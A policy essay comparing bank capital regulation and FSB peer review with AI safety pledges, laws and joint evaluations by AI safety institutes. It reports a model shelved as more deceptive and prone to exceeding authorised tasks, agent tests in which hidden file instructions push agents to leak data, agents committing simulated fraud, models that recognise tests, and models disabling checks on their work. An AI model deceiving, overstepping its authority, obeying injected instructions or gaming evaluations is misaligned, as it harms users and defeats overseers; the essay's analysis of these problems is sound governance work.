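Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company publicly not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 a new version dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe. Signatories of a public statement in November gave this decision as one reason for calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

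Anthropic's argument is serious, and British and European regulators reasoned in much the same way when they delayed parts of Basel III. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. If competition is a good enough reason to drop a promise to pause, outsiders should not have relied much on the promise in the first place. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the accountability of such commitments as "failing", partly because companies revise them unilaterally, and warns that when one company weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

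Anthropic seems to have kept the Seoul promise to be transparent about changes. Zhu found that it has published a marked-up copy with every revision of its policy since version 2.2, which makes it the most open of the twelve companies in this respect. It is less clear whether dropping the pause commitments fits the rest of the Seoul text. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy models above their thresholds, but they also reserved the right to change their approach, and nobody has the authority to decide which provision takes priority.

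In September 2026, however, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

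This is good evidence that a company's own standard can stop a product launch even when rivals are releasing models every few weeks, but weaker evidence that pledges work. A deceptive model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to hold it back. If OpenAI had lowered its standard and released the model, the Seoul commitments would have given nobody the power to stop it, and Anthropic was just as free to decide either way.

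After a company cancels a release, its staff could still use the model to write code or run experiments, where deception or unauthorised actions could do serious damage. A pledge that covers only release would not apply to this internal use. The Seoul commitments refer to developing as well as deploying a model, but they require risk assessments before and during training only "as appropriate". The shutdown promise in the Paris Call explicitly covers internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a new requirement to review a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release, though OpenAI still runs these reviews itself.

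### Where law now makes the pledges enforceable

AI companies wrote their frameworks before legislators in Europe and two American states started to give them legal force, which reverses the order in banking.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
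| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The European Union has come closest to the banking model. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. They can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign it must maintain a safety framework and send it and every update to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict its availability on the European market or withdraw it.

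Most of those powers resemble a bank supervisor's, although the Commission has been able to use them for only four months. Two gaps remain. The Code largely lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable. The Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the European market, so they may not cover a model that only its own staff use.

California's SB 53 also covers internal use. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and can be fined for breaking it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that this is the wrong requirement, because a company can explain why it changed its framework without listing what changed. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

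Penalising a company for breaking its own rules also gives it a reason to write vaguer ones. SB 53 limits this to some extent by specifying subjects that every framework must address. Companies can still keep their legal obligations separate from their more ambitious pledges. Since December 2025 Anthropic has had a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pause commitments. The fines are also low. SB 53 defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a single violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

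New York's RAISE Act will add a duty to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, unless Congress overrides state AI laws first. It also creates an office to oversee large AI developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The department's bank examiners use a capital ratio that the law defines the same way for every bank, but the new office will start with frameworks in which each developer has chosen its own thresholds.

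## What can be measured: capital ratios and AI evaluations

A bank examiner can check a capital ratio because the Basel standards define both capital and risk-weighted assets. Basel III requires banks to hold common equity, which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, equal to at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. Common equity is the best-quality capital. Total capital must be at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, a minimum that dates from the 1988 Accord, and weaker kinds of capital, such as some long-term debt, can make up part of the rest.

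The next layer above the minimum is a "conservation buffer" of another 2.5% in common equity, and a bank that dips into it faces restrictions on payouts. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues, 2026) explains that a bank that falls below the minimum itself counts as no longer viable, and the authorities responsible for failing banks step in. The world's largest banks face further layers. At the end of 2025, their total requirements averaged between almost 12% and almost 17%, depending on the home jurisdiction.

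Basel III also introduced a leverage ratio, which is capital divided by the bank's total exposures, without risk weights. The minimum is 3%. The Committee intended this crude measure as a backstop in case the risk weights were wrong.

### The same bank, two ratios

The table below shows a hypothetical bank with assets of 100 and capital of 5.12, all common equity. The weights are illustrative. In the last column, the bank has replaced the standard weight for company loans with a lower one from its own model.

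| | Amount | Standard weight | Risk-weighted | With the bank's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | 50 | 100% | 50 | 35 (weight of 70%) |
| Mortgages | 40 | 35% | 14 | 14 |
| Government bonds | 10 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 64 | 49 |
| Capital ratio | | | 8% | 10.4% |
| Leverage ratio | | | 5.12% | 5.12% |

With the standard weights, the bank is exactly at the 8% minimum and has nothing in its buffer. If it uses its own model instead, the buffer is almost full and the bank can pay dividends fairly freely. Its loans and capital are the same either way, but only the leverage ratio reflects this.

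The model may well be accurate. Some banks do lend to safer companies than others, and regulators allow internal models so that capital requirements reflect this. The leverage ratio would also be a poor replacement, since a bank could sell its government bonds and lend the money to start-ups without changing the ratio. But an examiner looking at the 10.4% has to judge whether the lower risk weight reflects safer borrowers or an estimate that suits the bank.

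The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports a test of how far such estimates diverged, in which 32 major international banks assessed the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed on how risky they were. For some outliers, the differences could move a capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction, so two banks with identical loans and identical capital could have reported 8% and 12%. Most banks were closer together than that. They disagreed most about lending to governments, which rarely default and so provide little data for a model.

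The exercise shows that banks' estimates differed, but it does not prove that any bank chose low figures on purpose. A wider study of more than 100 banks, in the same report, found that most of the variation in risk-weighted assets came from real differences in what the banks owned. Still, banks had a reason to prefer low estimates, and sparse data made those estimates hard to challenge.

The Committee's main answer was the output floor of 2017, which limits how much a bank can gain from using its own model. A bank must count its risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5% of the standard figure. For the bank in the example, this floor is 46.4. Its modelled figure of 49 is higher, so the floor would have no effect. If the model cut the weight on company loans to 50%, modelled risk-weighted assets would fall to 39 and the ratio would rise to 13.1%, but the floor would limit the ratio to 11%.

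Countries are introducing the floor at different speeds. China applied it in full from the start, Japan will apply it in full in 2029, and Canada has paused at 67.5%. The American proposal of March 2026 has no floor, but it would stop banks from using their own models for credit and operational risk. The choice between banks' own models and standard weights still makes a large difference. Baudino and colleagues calculate that, for the largest banks in the European banking union, Canada, Japan and Switzerland, the median ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets is 28%, and would be 44% if the banks used standard weights throughout. A bank's capital ratio would fall by more than a third if it moved from 28% to 44%.

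The capital ratio, the best-known number in financial regulation, is partly an estimate, and banks have had decades to learn how to raise it cheaply. It has still been very useful, because the disputes are about risk weights, which supervisors can compare, limit or overrule, and everyone agrees that a higher ratio is safer, other things being equal.

### Counting training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, is the AI measure closest in simplicity to a capital ratio. A common way to estimate it is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

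Legislators have used training compute to decide which models their rules cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties, although the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one.

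Compute is a useful measure for a regulator because a developer knows the approximate figure before training starts, and its hardware records or cloud bills can confirm it afterwards. But a compute threshold, unlike a capital ratio, determines what a rule covers. Like the asset threshold that exempted Silicon Valley Bank from a Basel liquidity rule, it can miss dangerous cases below the line.

By late 2026 this weakness clearly mattered in practice. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent growth in model capabilities. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too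 high, so outsiders can't reliably work out the compute used without the developer's records.

Anthropic has an interest in where regulators set compute thresholds, but it knows how it trained its own models. SB 53 requires a published report for each new model above its threshold, and most of the year's Claude models seem to fall outside that requirement. Regulators could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many unremarkable models too, and they would probably have to lower it again as algorithms improved. Compute remains a reasonable first filter, especially for very large training runs, but it cannot show whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

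### What a test score can show

Capability evaluations test for the risk more directly. A tester gives a model a set of tasks, such as breaking into simulated computer systems, and counts how many it completes. The result covers only a sample of the tasks the tester might have set, although it resembles a ratio that an examiner could compare with a limit.

Suppose a rule prohibits models that can complete more than 35% of a certain class of hacking tasks. A tester gives a model 200 of these tasks, and it completes 60, or 30%. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 36%. The limit lies inside that range, so the tester can't determine whether the model complies. If the model kept completing 30%, the tester would need about 320 tasks to bring the top of the range down to 35%.

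The rule could settle such cases by specifying who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that a model is below the limit, it passes only if the whole interval is below 35%, so this one fails. If the regulator has to show that a model is above the limit, it fails only if the whole interval is above 35%, so this one passes. The choice also affects testing, because a developer with the burden of proof would want more tasks, whereas one without it would be better off with fewer.

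Even this calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and representative, that the tester set up the model properly and that the grading is correct. The three joint tests that the Network had published by November 2026 show how often these assumptions fail. Their main purpose was to find out how institutes in different countries could test together, so the problems they uncovered are more informative than the scores.

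### Three institutes, one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. For one benchmark, a set of school mathematics problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, yet the model scored 96.4% in the American test and 89.9% in Singapore's, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

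The teams shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Nobody had misunderstood the test or tried to influence the result, and an outsider who saw only the two percentages could not have told which was wrong.

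The second disagreement was harder to resolve, because none of the teams had made a mistake. They had deliberately given the model different instructions for a reading-comprehension test. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions, while the American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. On a measure that combines accuracy and completeness, the model scored 73.3 in the British team's test, 77.5 in the Singaporean team's and 82.7 in the American team's.

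The British and American margins of error were less than half a point each. Under a hypothetical limit of 80, the American institute would have found a clear breach, while the British institute would have found clear compliance. Running more questions would not have resolved the disagreement, because the margin covers only chance variation and the difference came from the instructions.

Capability elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's abilities. For a dangerous ability, the higher score is usually the relevant one, because a determined criminal will also look for instructions that work. But a developer that wants to stay below a limit has an incentive to report a low score, and can get one by not trying very hard to elicit the ability. This resembles a bank choosing a low risk weight, except that bank supervisors approve internal models and can compare them across banks.

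### Who grades the answers

Many evaluations have no single correct answer, so someone has to judge whether a response is harmful. Testers increasingly use another AI model to grade responses because humans are slow and expensive. The Network's second exercise, in early 2025, examined how well AI grading works in ten languages. Singapore's institute led the exercise and ran two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Institutes in the other countries then graded the answers in the languages they knew.

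In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the automated grader and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin Chinese answers. The disagreement rate was above 5% for six of the ten languages. The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. For example, when asked whether a lock of hair from a named person could be used for a DNA test, the model recommended getting legal advice but also explained what the test would require. Only the automated grader accepted this answer.

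Human judgement is the best available standard here, but it varies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* notes that reviewers found room for interpretation even within a single language. The right answer can also depend on national law. Canada's team, which graded the Cantonese responses, pointed out that a prompt meant to test copyright protection used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright in Canada expired in 2016. Helping with that request would be harmless in Canada but might be unlawful in another member country.

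### Agents, broken tests and simulations

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore's institute led the first of two strands, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. An agent might be asked to commit fraud, or be given an innocent request to read a file that contained hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger. The agent passed if it handled the task safely.

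The two agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average, well below the rates for ordinary conversation in the previous exercise. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *International Joint Testing Exercise* against reading much into the exact figures. Each agent attempted 156 tasks once in each language. At a pass rate of 46%, that sample size alone gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The automated graders also did worse than in the previous exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

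Some of the apparent safety was due to incompetence. Canada's team found that on the data-leak tasks the weaker agent scored eight points better in Farsi than in English. The team thought this was because the agent was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi and often failed to operate the translated tools. It expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A score that improves when a model is less capable would badly mislead a regulator, particularly if a developer later released a more capable version under the same approval.

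The second strand, led by the British institute, tested how well two other models could solve hacking puzzles. Several changes, such as removing one of the tools or rewording the instructions, made no significant difference. Doubling the text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, added almost no successes. Making the models' output more random reduced one model's success rate but had little effect on the other's, so institutes cannot assume that identical settings are equally fair to every model.

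Faults in the tests were a bigger concern. On one of the two sets of puzzles, a keyword search found signs of faults, such as missing files and failed connections, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Most affected puzzles could still be solved another way, so it is unclear how many successes the faults prevented. But they made the models look less capable than they were, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

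The models were inconsistent too. One model made ten attempts at each of 79 puzzles and solved 45 of them on some attempts but not others. A rule would have to specify whether one success in ten counts as having the ability. One success is probably enough for a hacker who can try repeatedly.

Some agents also noticed that the situation was artificial. In the fraud tests, one agent was asked to invent an identity and apply for a US Social Security number with it. It complied, and commented that people should use such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases of this kind in the English tests alone. These agents seem to have complied partly because they thought nothing was real, which would make them look more dangerous than they are. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model behaves better when it recognises a test and so looks safer than it is. Testers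 who don't know which effect is stronger can't simply correct the score.

Banks have a milder version of the same problem. Some shrink their balance sheets shortly before a reporting date and expand them afterwards. The Basel Committee responded by requiring banks to disclose daily averages for some of the positions involved. The closest AI equivalent would be to measure how models behave in ordinary use, but developers have most of the records of that use and outsiders rarely see them.

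Few members can run all these checks themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading them also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from grading answers to writing new fraud tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. The United States helped lead the first exercise but did not take part in the third, although the hacking strand used test software that its institute had built. If only a few institutes can repeat a test, the others have to accept its result largely on trust.

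### The Network's first best-practice document

In July 2026, twenty months after its launch, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* deals with many of the problems that the joint tests had uncovered, and it builds on a draft by the American institute. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) had already noted that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of the American institute's own efforts.

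Once evaluators have defined their objective, they should choose a benchmark that fits it. They should check that it is neither too easy nor too hard to distinguish between models, and consider whether the model may have seen the questions during training. They should score every model the same way, but can vary the instructions and settings if the aim is to find out the most a model can do. Under this guidance, the British and American reading scores of 2024 could both be legitimate, provided each team explained its purpose and recorded its choices. The ten-point gap would remain, but readers could understand it.

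The Network's most concrete advice concerns elicitation. If evaluators adjust their instructions until a model does well and then report its score on the same questions, the score will be too high. The Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three groups: a handful for initial exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning the instructions and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. It calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more.

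This good practice leaves fewer tasks for the final score, perhaps 50 of the 200 hacking tasks in the earlier example. If the model completed 30% of them, the 95% interval would widen from 24–36% to roughly 17–43%. An evaluator needs a much larger set of tasks to tune the model properly and still get a precise score, and good hacking or biology tasks are expensive to write.

Much of the remaining advice is about leaving a record that others can check. Evaluators should keep full logs and note which company's servers ran the model, how much reasoning it was allowed and whether its safeguards were switched on. They should run several attempts per question, report the uncertainty and compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. They should also look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online or disabling the checks on its work.

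The Network offers less guidance on models that recognise tests. It asks evaluators to report any sign of recognition and discuss how it might have affected the results. But a model may recognise a test even if its output doesn't mention it, and the document does not settle how to measure this. It also doesn't make clear which of its many recommended steps evaluators with little money should do first. An article by the French institute, which AISI published alongside the document, suggests starting from the decision that the results will inform and doing quick tests before expensive ones.

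The document's largest limitation is its scope. It covers automated tests that use existing benchmarks to measure what a model can do. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, assessments that need specialist knowledge, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It also leaves tests of agents mostly to other guidance, though much of its advice applies to them and the Network plans to work on them next. These kinds of evaluation are the most likely to show whether a model could carry out a cyberattack on its own or help an amateur make a biological weapon.

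Interpreting the results is out of scope too, so the Network sets no level at which a score becomes worrying. According to AISI, the Network's discussions had, as of February 2026, left open whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how what is measured could lead to real harm. Banks' internal models include this link, since a risk weight depends on how likely a borrower is to default and how much the bank would then lose. One proposal, modelled on Basel's countercyclical buffer, would combine several AI measures into a warning index, but someone would still have to decide what each measure means for safety.

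AI evaluations are also harder to publish than capital ratios. A bank can publish its capital ratio, and most of the calculation behind it, without becoming less safe. If an institute publishes its test questions, developers may train on them, and some questions could help people who want to cause harm. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible while withholding such material. An outside expert could then check the method but might have to take the most important results on trust.

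A regulator could still enforce much of the Network's guidance even without agreement on a safe score. It could require developers to keep a separate set of questions for the final test, report the margin of error and hand over complete logs. An examiner with technical training could check this in much the same way at every company, and would catch a developer that had tested its model carelessly. But if a carefully tested model scored 30%, someone with the authority to do so would still have to decide whether that was too high.

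## Shared expertise and peer review among officials

Bank supervisors also make judgements that cannot be reduced to a ratio, such as whether a bank's own model rates its borrowers too generously. Supervisors abroad influence those judgements in two separate ways, through shared expertise and through peer review. Shared expertise leads officials to trust each other's work, and it can do so for years without anything being published. A bad peer review damages a member's reputation, so peer review depends on having an audience whose opinion the member cares about.

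### The case for networks of regulators

In *A New World Order*, Slaughter (2004) made the best-known case for shared expertise. She described a world in which parts of governments, such as antitrust agencies and securities regulators, deal directly with their counterparts abroad instead of going through diplomats. Officials who regularly exchange information learn whose work they can rely on and copy methods that succeed elsewhere. They also guard their reputations, because they will need the same colleagues' help again. Slaughter quotes Joel Klein, a former head of US antitrust enforcement, on the value of workshops where officials who pursue cartels can "meet one another and try to solve common practical problems".

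The best evidence for this view comes from routine enforcement, and the networks' critics accept it. The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier summarised his case against the networks in a blog post, *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009). He still found that securities regulators in developed markets had coordinated fraud cases fairly well, and that antitrust agencies had reduced delays and inconsistencies in reviewing international mergers.

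It is harder to show that contact changes what officials think, because agencies that cooperate well may have agreed beforehand. In a 1992 study of the first Basel Accord, Ethan Kapstein concluded that the central bankers had not started from a shared view, and that a deal between the United States and Britain was a major reason the others agreed. Researchers also disagree about what counts as success, and agencies differ in many ways besides the networks they belong to. In *What Makes Networks Effective*, Zaring (2009) tried to limit those differences by comparing five networks that one agency, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, had joined.

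### When the costs fall unevenly

Verdier's main objection is that regulators answer to people at home. This hardly matters when every country gains from a common rule, but when the choice of rule determines which country bears the cost, officials defend their own country's interests. They have little to trade, since a bank regulator can't offer a concession on drug approvals in return for a stricter capital rule. The network then either weakens the standard or adopts the one its most powerful members want. Afterwards, domestic firms press each regulator to apply the standard loosely, and Verdier thought the networks could neither monitor nor prevent this.

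Verdier's best evidence is the Basel Committee's history. The 1988 Accord raised bank capital around the world in the early 1990s, but banks gradually won looser treatment from their national regulators. Banking interests then drove the Committee's next major revision, Basel II, which brought capital requirements closer to the banks' own measures of risk. By the time his article appeared, the financial crisis had exposed the flaws in that approach.

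A reply on the same blog, Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), asked whether treaties do any better. It argued that bodies such as the United Nations often do little because nearly every country has joined. It also defended coordination as a real achievement, comparing it to contracts, most of which people sign because both sides expect to gain. But it conceded that the Basel Committee and the other financial networks had barely responded to the crisis, and that the G20's political leaders had taken over.

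This exchange took place before the FSB and the Basel Committee introduced their current reviews, so Verdier's point about monitoring is partly out of date. His point about enforcement has held up better. The EU kept its discount on small-business loans after receiving a failing grade, and the FSB's interim review in 2025 found gaps that had remained despite what A&O Shearman's *FSB issues letter and G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* calls an active monitoring programme.

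Most of the Network's work so far benefits every member. A common format for test results saves each institute effort, and no country loses much if the members choose a different one. The United States would lose far more than Kenya or Australia from a limit on dangerous capabilities that delayed new models, because American companies train most of the leading models. If Verdier is right, agreement on formats is a poor guide to whether the members could agree on limits.

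### An FSB peer review from start to finish

The FSB began regular peer reviews in 2010 (FSB, *Peer Reviews*). Thematic reviews cover one subject across all members, while country reviews usually cover one or two subjects in a single member. The *Handbook for FSB Peer Reviews* (2017) describes the procedure, and the FSB's *Peer Review of Switzerland* (2024) is a good example.

In 2022–23, Switzerland volunteered for a review of its rules for letting a very large bank fail without a taxpayer bailout. An FSB standing committee chooses the topics of such reviews, but the secretariat first consults the country to agree on the scope, which gives the country some influence over which of its weaknesses the reviewers examine. The committee settled the scope of the Swiss review before UBS took over Credit Suisse in an emergency deal in 2023, so the review covered rules that had just been tested in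 practice.

Arthur Yuen of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority led the team. Its other five members came from the central banks of Australia, Italy and England, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the EU authority that handles failing banks. Under the handbook, each member of a country team should expect five to six weeks of full-time work spread over six to nine months, at their employer's expense. The work also builds shared expertise, because reviewers spend those weeks studying how colleagues abroad do the same job.

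The country under review answers a questionnaire within two months, and the review team makes a short visit. National authorities collect any confidential information about firms, and reviewers can see it only under a confidentiality agreement. The FSB's secretariat leads the drafting, and the country can correct errors and add its own comments.

After the standing committee discusses a draft, as it did the Swiss one in November 2023, the Plenary has to approve the report. The Plenary decides by consensus, which for peer reviews means that no single country can block a report that a clear majority supports. The reviewed country can ask the Plenary to delete highly market-sensitive information, but not information that is merely politically awkward.

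The FSB published the report on 29 February 2024. The handbook rules out grades, so the reviewers gave their verdict in words. They praised Switzerland for capital and liquidity requirements above the international minimum, then made ten recommendations. They wanted FINMA, the supervisor, to have more resources and new powers to act against individual managers and to publish its enforcement proceedings. They also criticised FINMA's reliance on outside auditors, who may hesitate to report serious problems because the banks pay them directly. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ quoted this criticism, so it reached an audience well beyond bank supervisors.

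The country reports on its progress one to two years later. If it falls behind, the FSB can write to it, discuss the matter with it in the Plenary or, at most, create more publicity by publishing the FSB's concerns online.

The Swiss case gives limited support to the idea that such pressure works. In its first review of Switzerland, in 2012, the FSB encouraged FINMA to increase its resources and improve its oversight of banks' auditors. Twelve years later the FSB made similar requests, although it acknowledged that FINMA had come to supervise the largest banks more intensively.

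Six weeks after the 2024 review, the Swiss government announced 22 measures. According to Homburger's *Swiss Federal Council publishes report on banking stability*, they covered several of the same subjects, including early intervention and liquidity in a crisis. But the government attributed its own inquiry to the size and speed of the Credit Suisse crisis, the need for state support and parliament's concerns. The peer review may have strengthened the case for particular measures, but Switzerland would almost certainly have acted without it. Better evidence that a review can change behaviour comes from 2014, when the American agencies decided to amend their rules while the Basel reviewers were still at work.

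### Where the AI institutes get their expertise

AI safety institutes share some of the features that made the financial networks effective. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) argued that the institutes are well placed to help write international standards because they combine in-house technical expertise with the credibility of a government body.

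Much of that expertise comes from frontier developers. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the British institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano, whom the American institute appointed as head of AI safety in 2024, had led research at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, moved in the other direction when she left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. These are only a few senior people, and other staff may have different backgrounds.

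Cooperation is easier among researchers who have worked at the same few companies, because they can compare methods without much explanation, much as bank supervisors can. But this background also connects them to the companies they test. Araujo and colleagues noted concerns that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. Bank supervisors also take jobs at banks, but a supervisor can learn the work and spend a whole career in public agencies. Few places outside the leading AI developers offer the same experience with frontier models. By July 2026 the expertise needed to test such models had increasingly moved into the private sector, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, co-written by a former chief AI adviser at NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute.

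The institutes also started with very different resources. Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024 that the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. A small team can learn a lot from a larger one, but it is in a weak position to challenge the larger team's results.

Companies also control access to the models. Most of the developers that promised access at Bletchley had reportedly not provided it by early 2024, but access has since improved. Later in 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations, each company in the United States still decides whether to grant access, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. A bank, by contrast, can't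 refuse access to its examiner because it disliked the last report. The European Commission now has a comparable legal power over AI models, but most of the Network's members do not.

### What the institutes share with each other

When the Network launched in November 2024, its members promised to share research findings, domestic evaluation results, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools "as appropriate". *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a way to decide what sharing is appropriate for these two institutes, which have the best access to frontier developers.

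When information would be useful to share, the institute first asks whether it is sensitive or belongs to a company, then whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or threaten national security. If both answers are no, it shares the information. If the risk is unclear, it decides case by case. If the risk is clear, it withholds the information from the Network for now but may still share it with a trusted ally.

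| Proposed treatment | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons from running an institute, research agendas, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents |
| Decide case by case | Early research results, detailed test methods, forecasts of capabilities and risks, test results once a model has been released |
| Keep from the Network for now | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, cyber incidents at developers, model weights and other trade secrets |

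Other institutes need the details of a test method to repeat an evaluation, but a method for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities could also help a criminal. Thurnherr's other main worry is that companies will stop cooperating. An institute without legal powers depends on their goodwill, and a company that fears its results will reach competitors may withhold its next model. She notes that this goodwill would matter less if governments gave the institutes power to demand information. She also warns against sharing so much that every institute uses the same methods and nobody checks them independently.

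Thurnherr bases the proposal on her own judgement of each category and calls it provisional. Still, it fits what the institutes have done in public. The British institute has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and the Network has published general guidance. The most sensitive known cooperation, the testing of unreleased models, involved only Britain and the United States. Thurnherr would share cautiously, or not at all, much of what a peer reviewer would most want to read, such as detailed methods and unpublished results.

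### Whether anyone has reviewed an AI institute

No government or AI safety institute appears to have undergone a formal, published review by its peers on AI safety, though several existing processes have some features of such a review.

| Process | What it examines | Who assesses it | Main difference from an FSB review |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima reporting | Developers' practices | The developers themselves | No outside official checks the answers |
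| The Network's joint tests | AI models | Several institutes together | No verdict on any institute |
| OECD country reviews of AI | National AI policy | OECD staff | More about skills, research and use of AI than frontier safety |
| UNESCO readiness assessments | National laws and institutions for AI | UNESCO with national experts | Concerned with AI ethics in general |

The Hiroshima process comes closest to regular reporting against an international text. Japan started it during its G7 presidency in 2023, and it produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire on how these organisations apply the code, covering subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

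Published answers to common questions make companies easier to compare, and a false answer could embarrass a company later. But taking part is voluntary, and each organisation describes its own practices. The process resembles the questionnaire in an FSB review, without the visit, the outside reviewers or the verdict. Because the questions go to companies, the answers would not reveal whether a government had given its institute too little staff or access.

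The joint tests come closer to checking the institutes' own work. Singapore's institute corrected a score after comparing its software with that of its British and American counterparts. This was a good use of shared expertise, but the exercise covered only one model and a few tests. It did not examine how an institute chooses which models to test or how its government responds to a worrying result.

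### What a review would need

A review would not require a binding standard, since the FSB can also review areas that have no international standard. Reviewers could already compare an institute's work with the Network's best-practice document of July 2026. They could check, for example, whether the institute kept full logs or set aside separate questions for the final score.

The staff time required would also be manageable. Lending one person for six weeks would take about 1% of a twelve-person institute's working time for the year. The FSB aims for about three country reviews a year, and at that rate the Network could review all ten members in just over three years. A bigger problem would be the shortage of reviewers who could challenge the British or American institute on technical grounds, but a review could also cover resources, independence and access to models, which take less specialist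 knowledge to assess.

The Network's members would first have to commit to being reviewed. FSB members have done so in their Charter, but the Network has no equivalent commitment. They would also need a rule that prevents the reviewed country from blocking publication, and someone to write the report, as the FSB's secretariat does for its members. The Network's coordinator, the United Kingdom, is a member, so it could hardly lead the drafting of its own review.

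Confidentiality would require the institutes to change their agreements with developers. The FSB's arrangement for bank data could serve as a model. The national institute would collect the material, and named reviewers would read it under a confidentiality agreement. According to the FSB's handbook, authorities may first need a firm's consent. An AI institute whose access depends on a company's goodwill would probably need that consent in most cases, so the company could limit what the reviewers learned about the institute.

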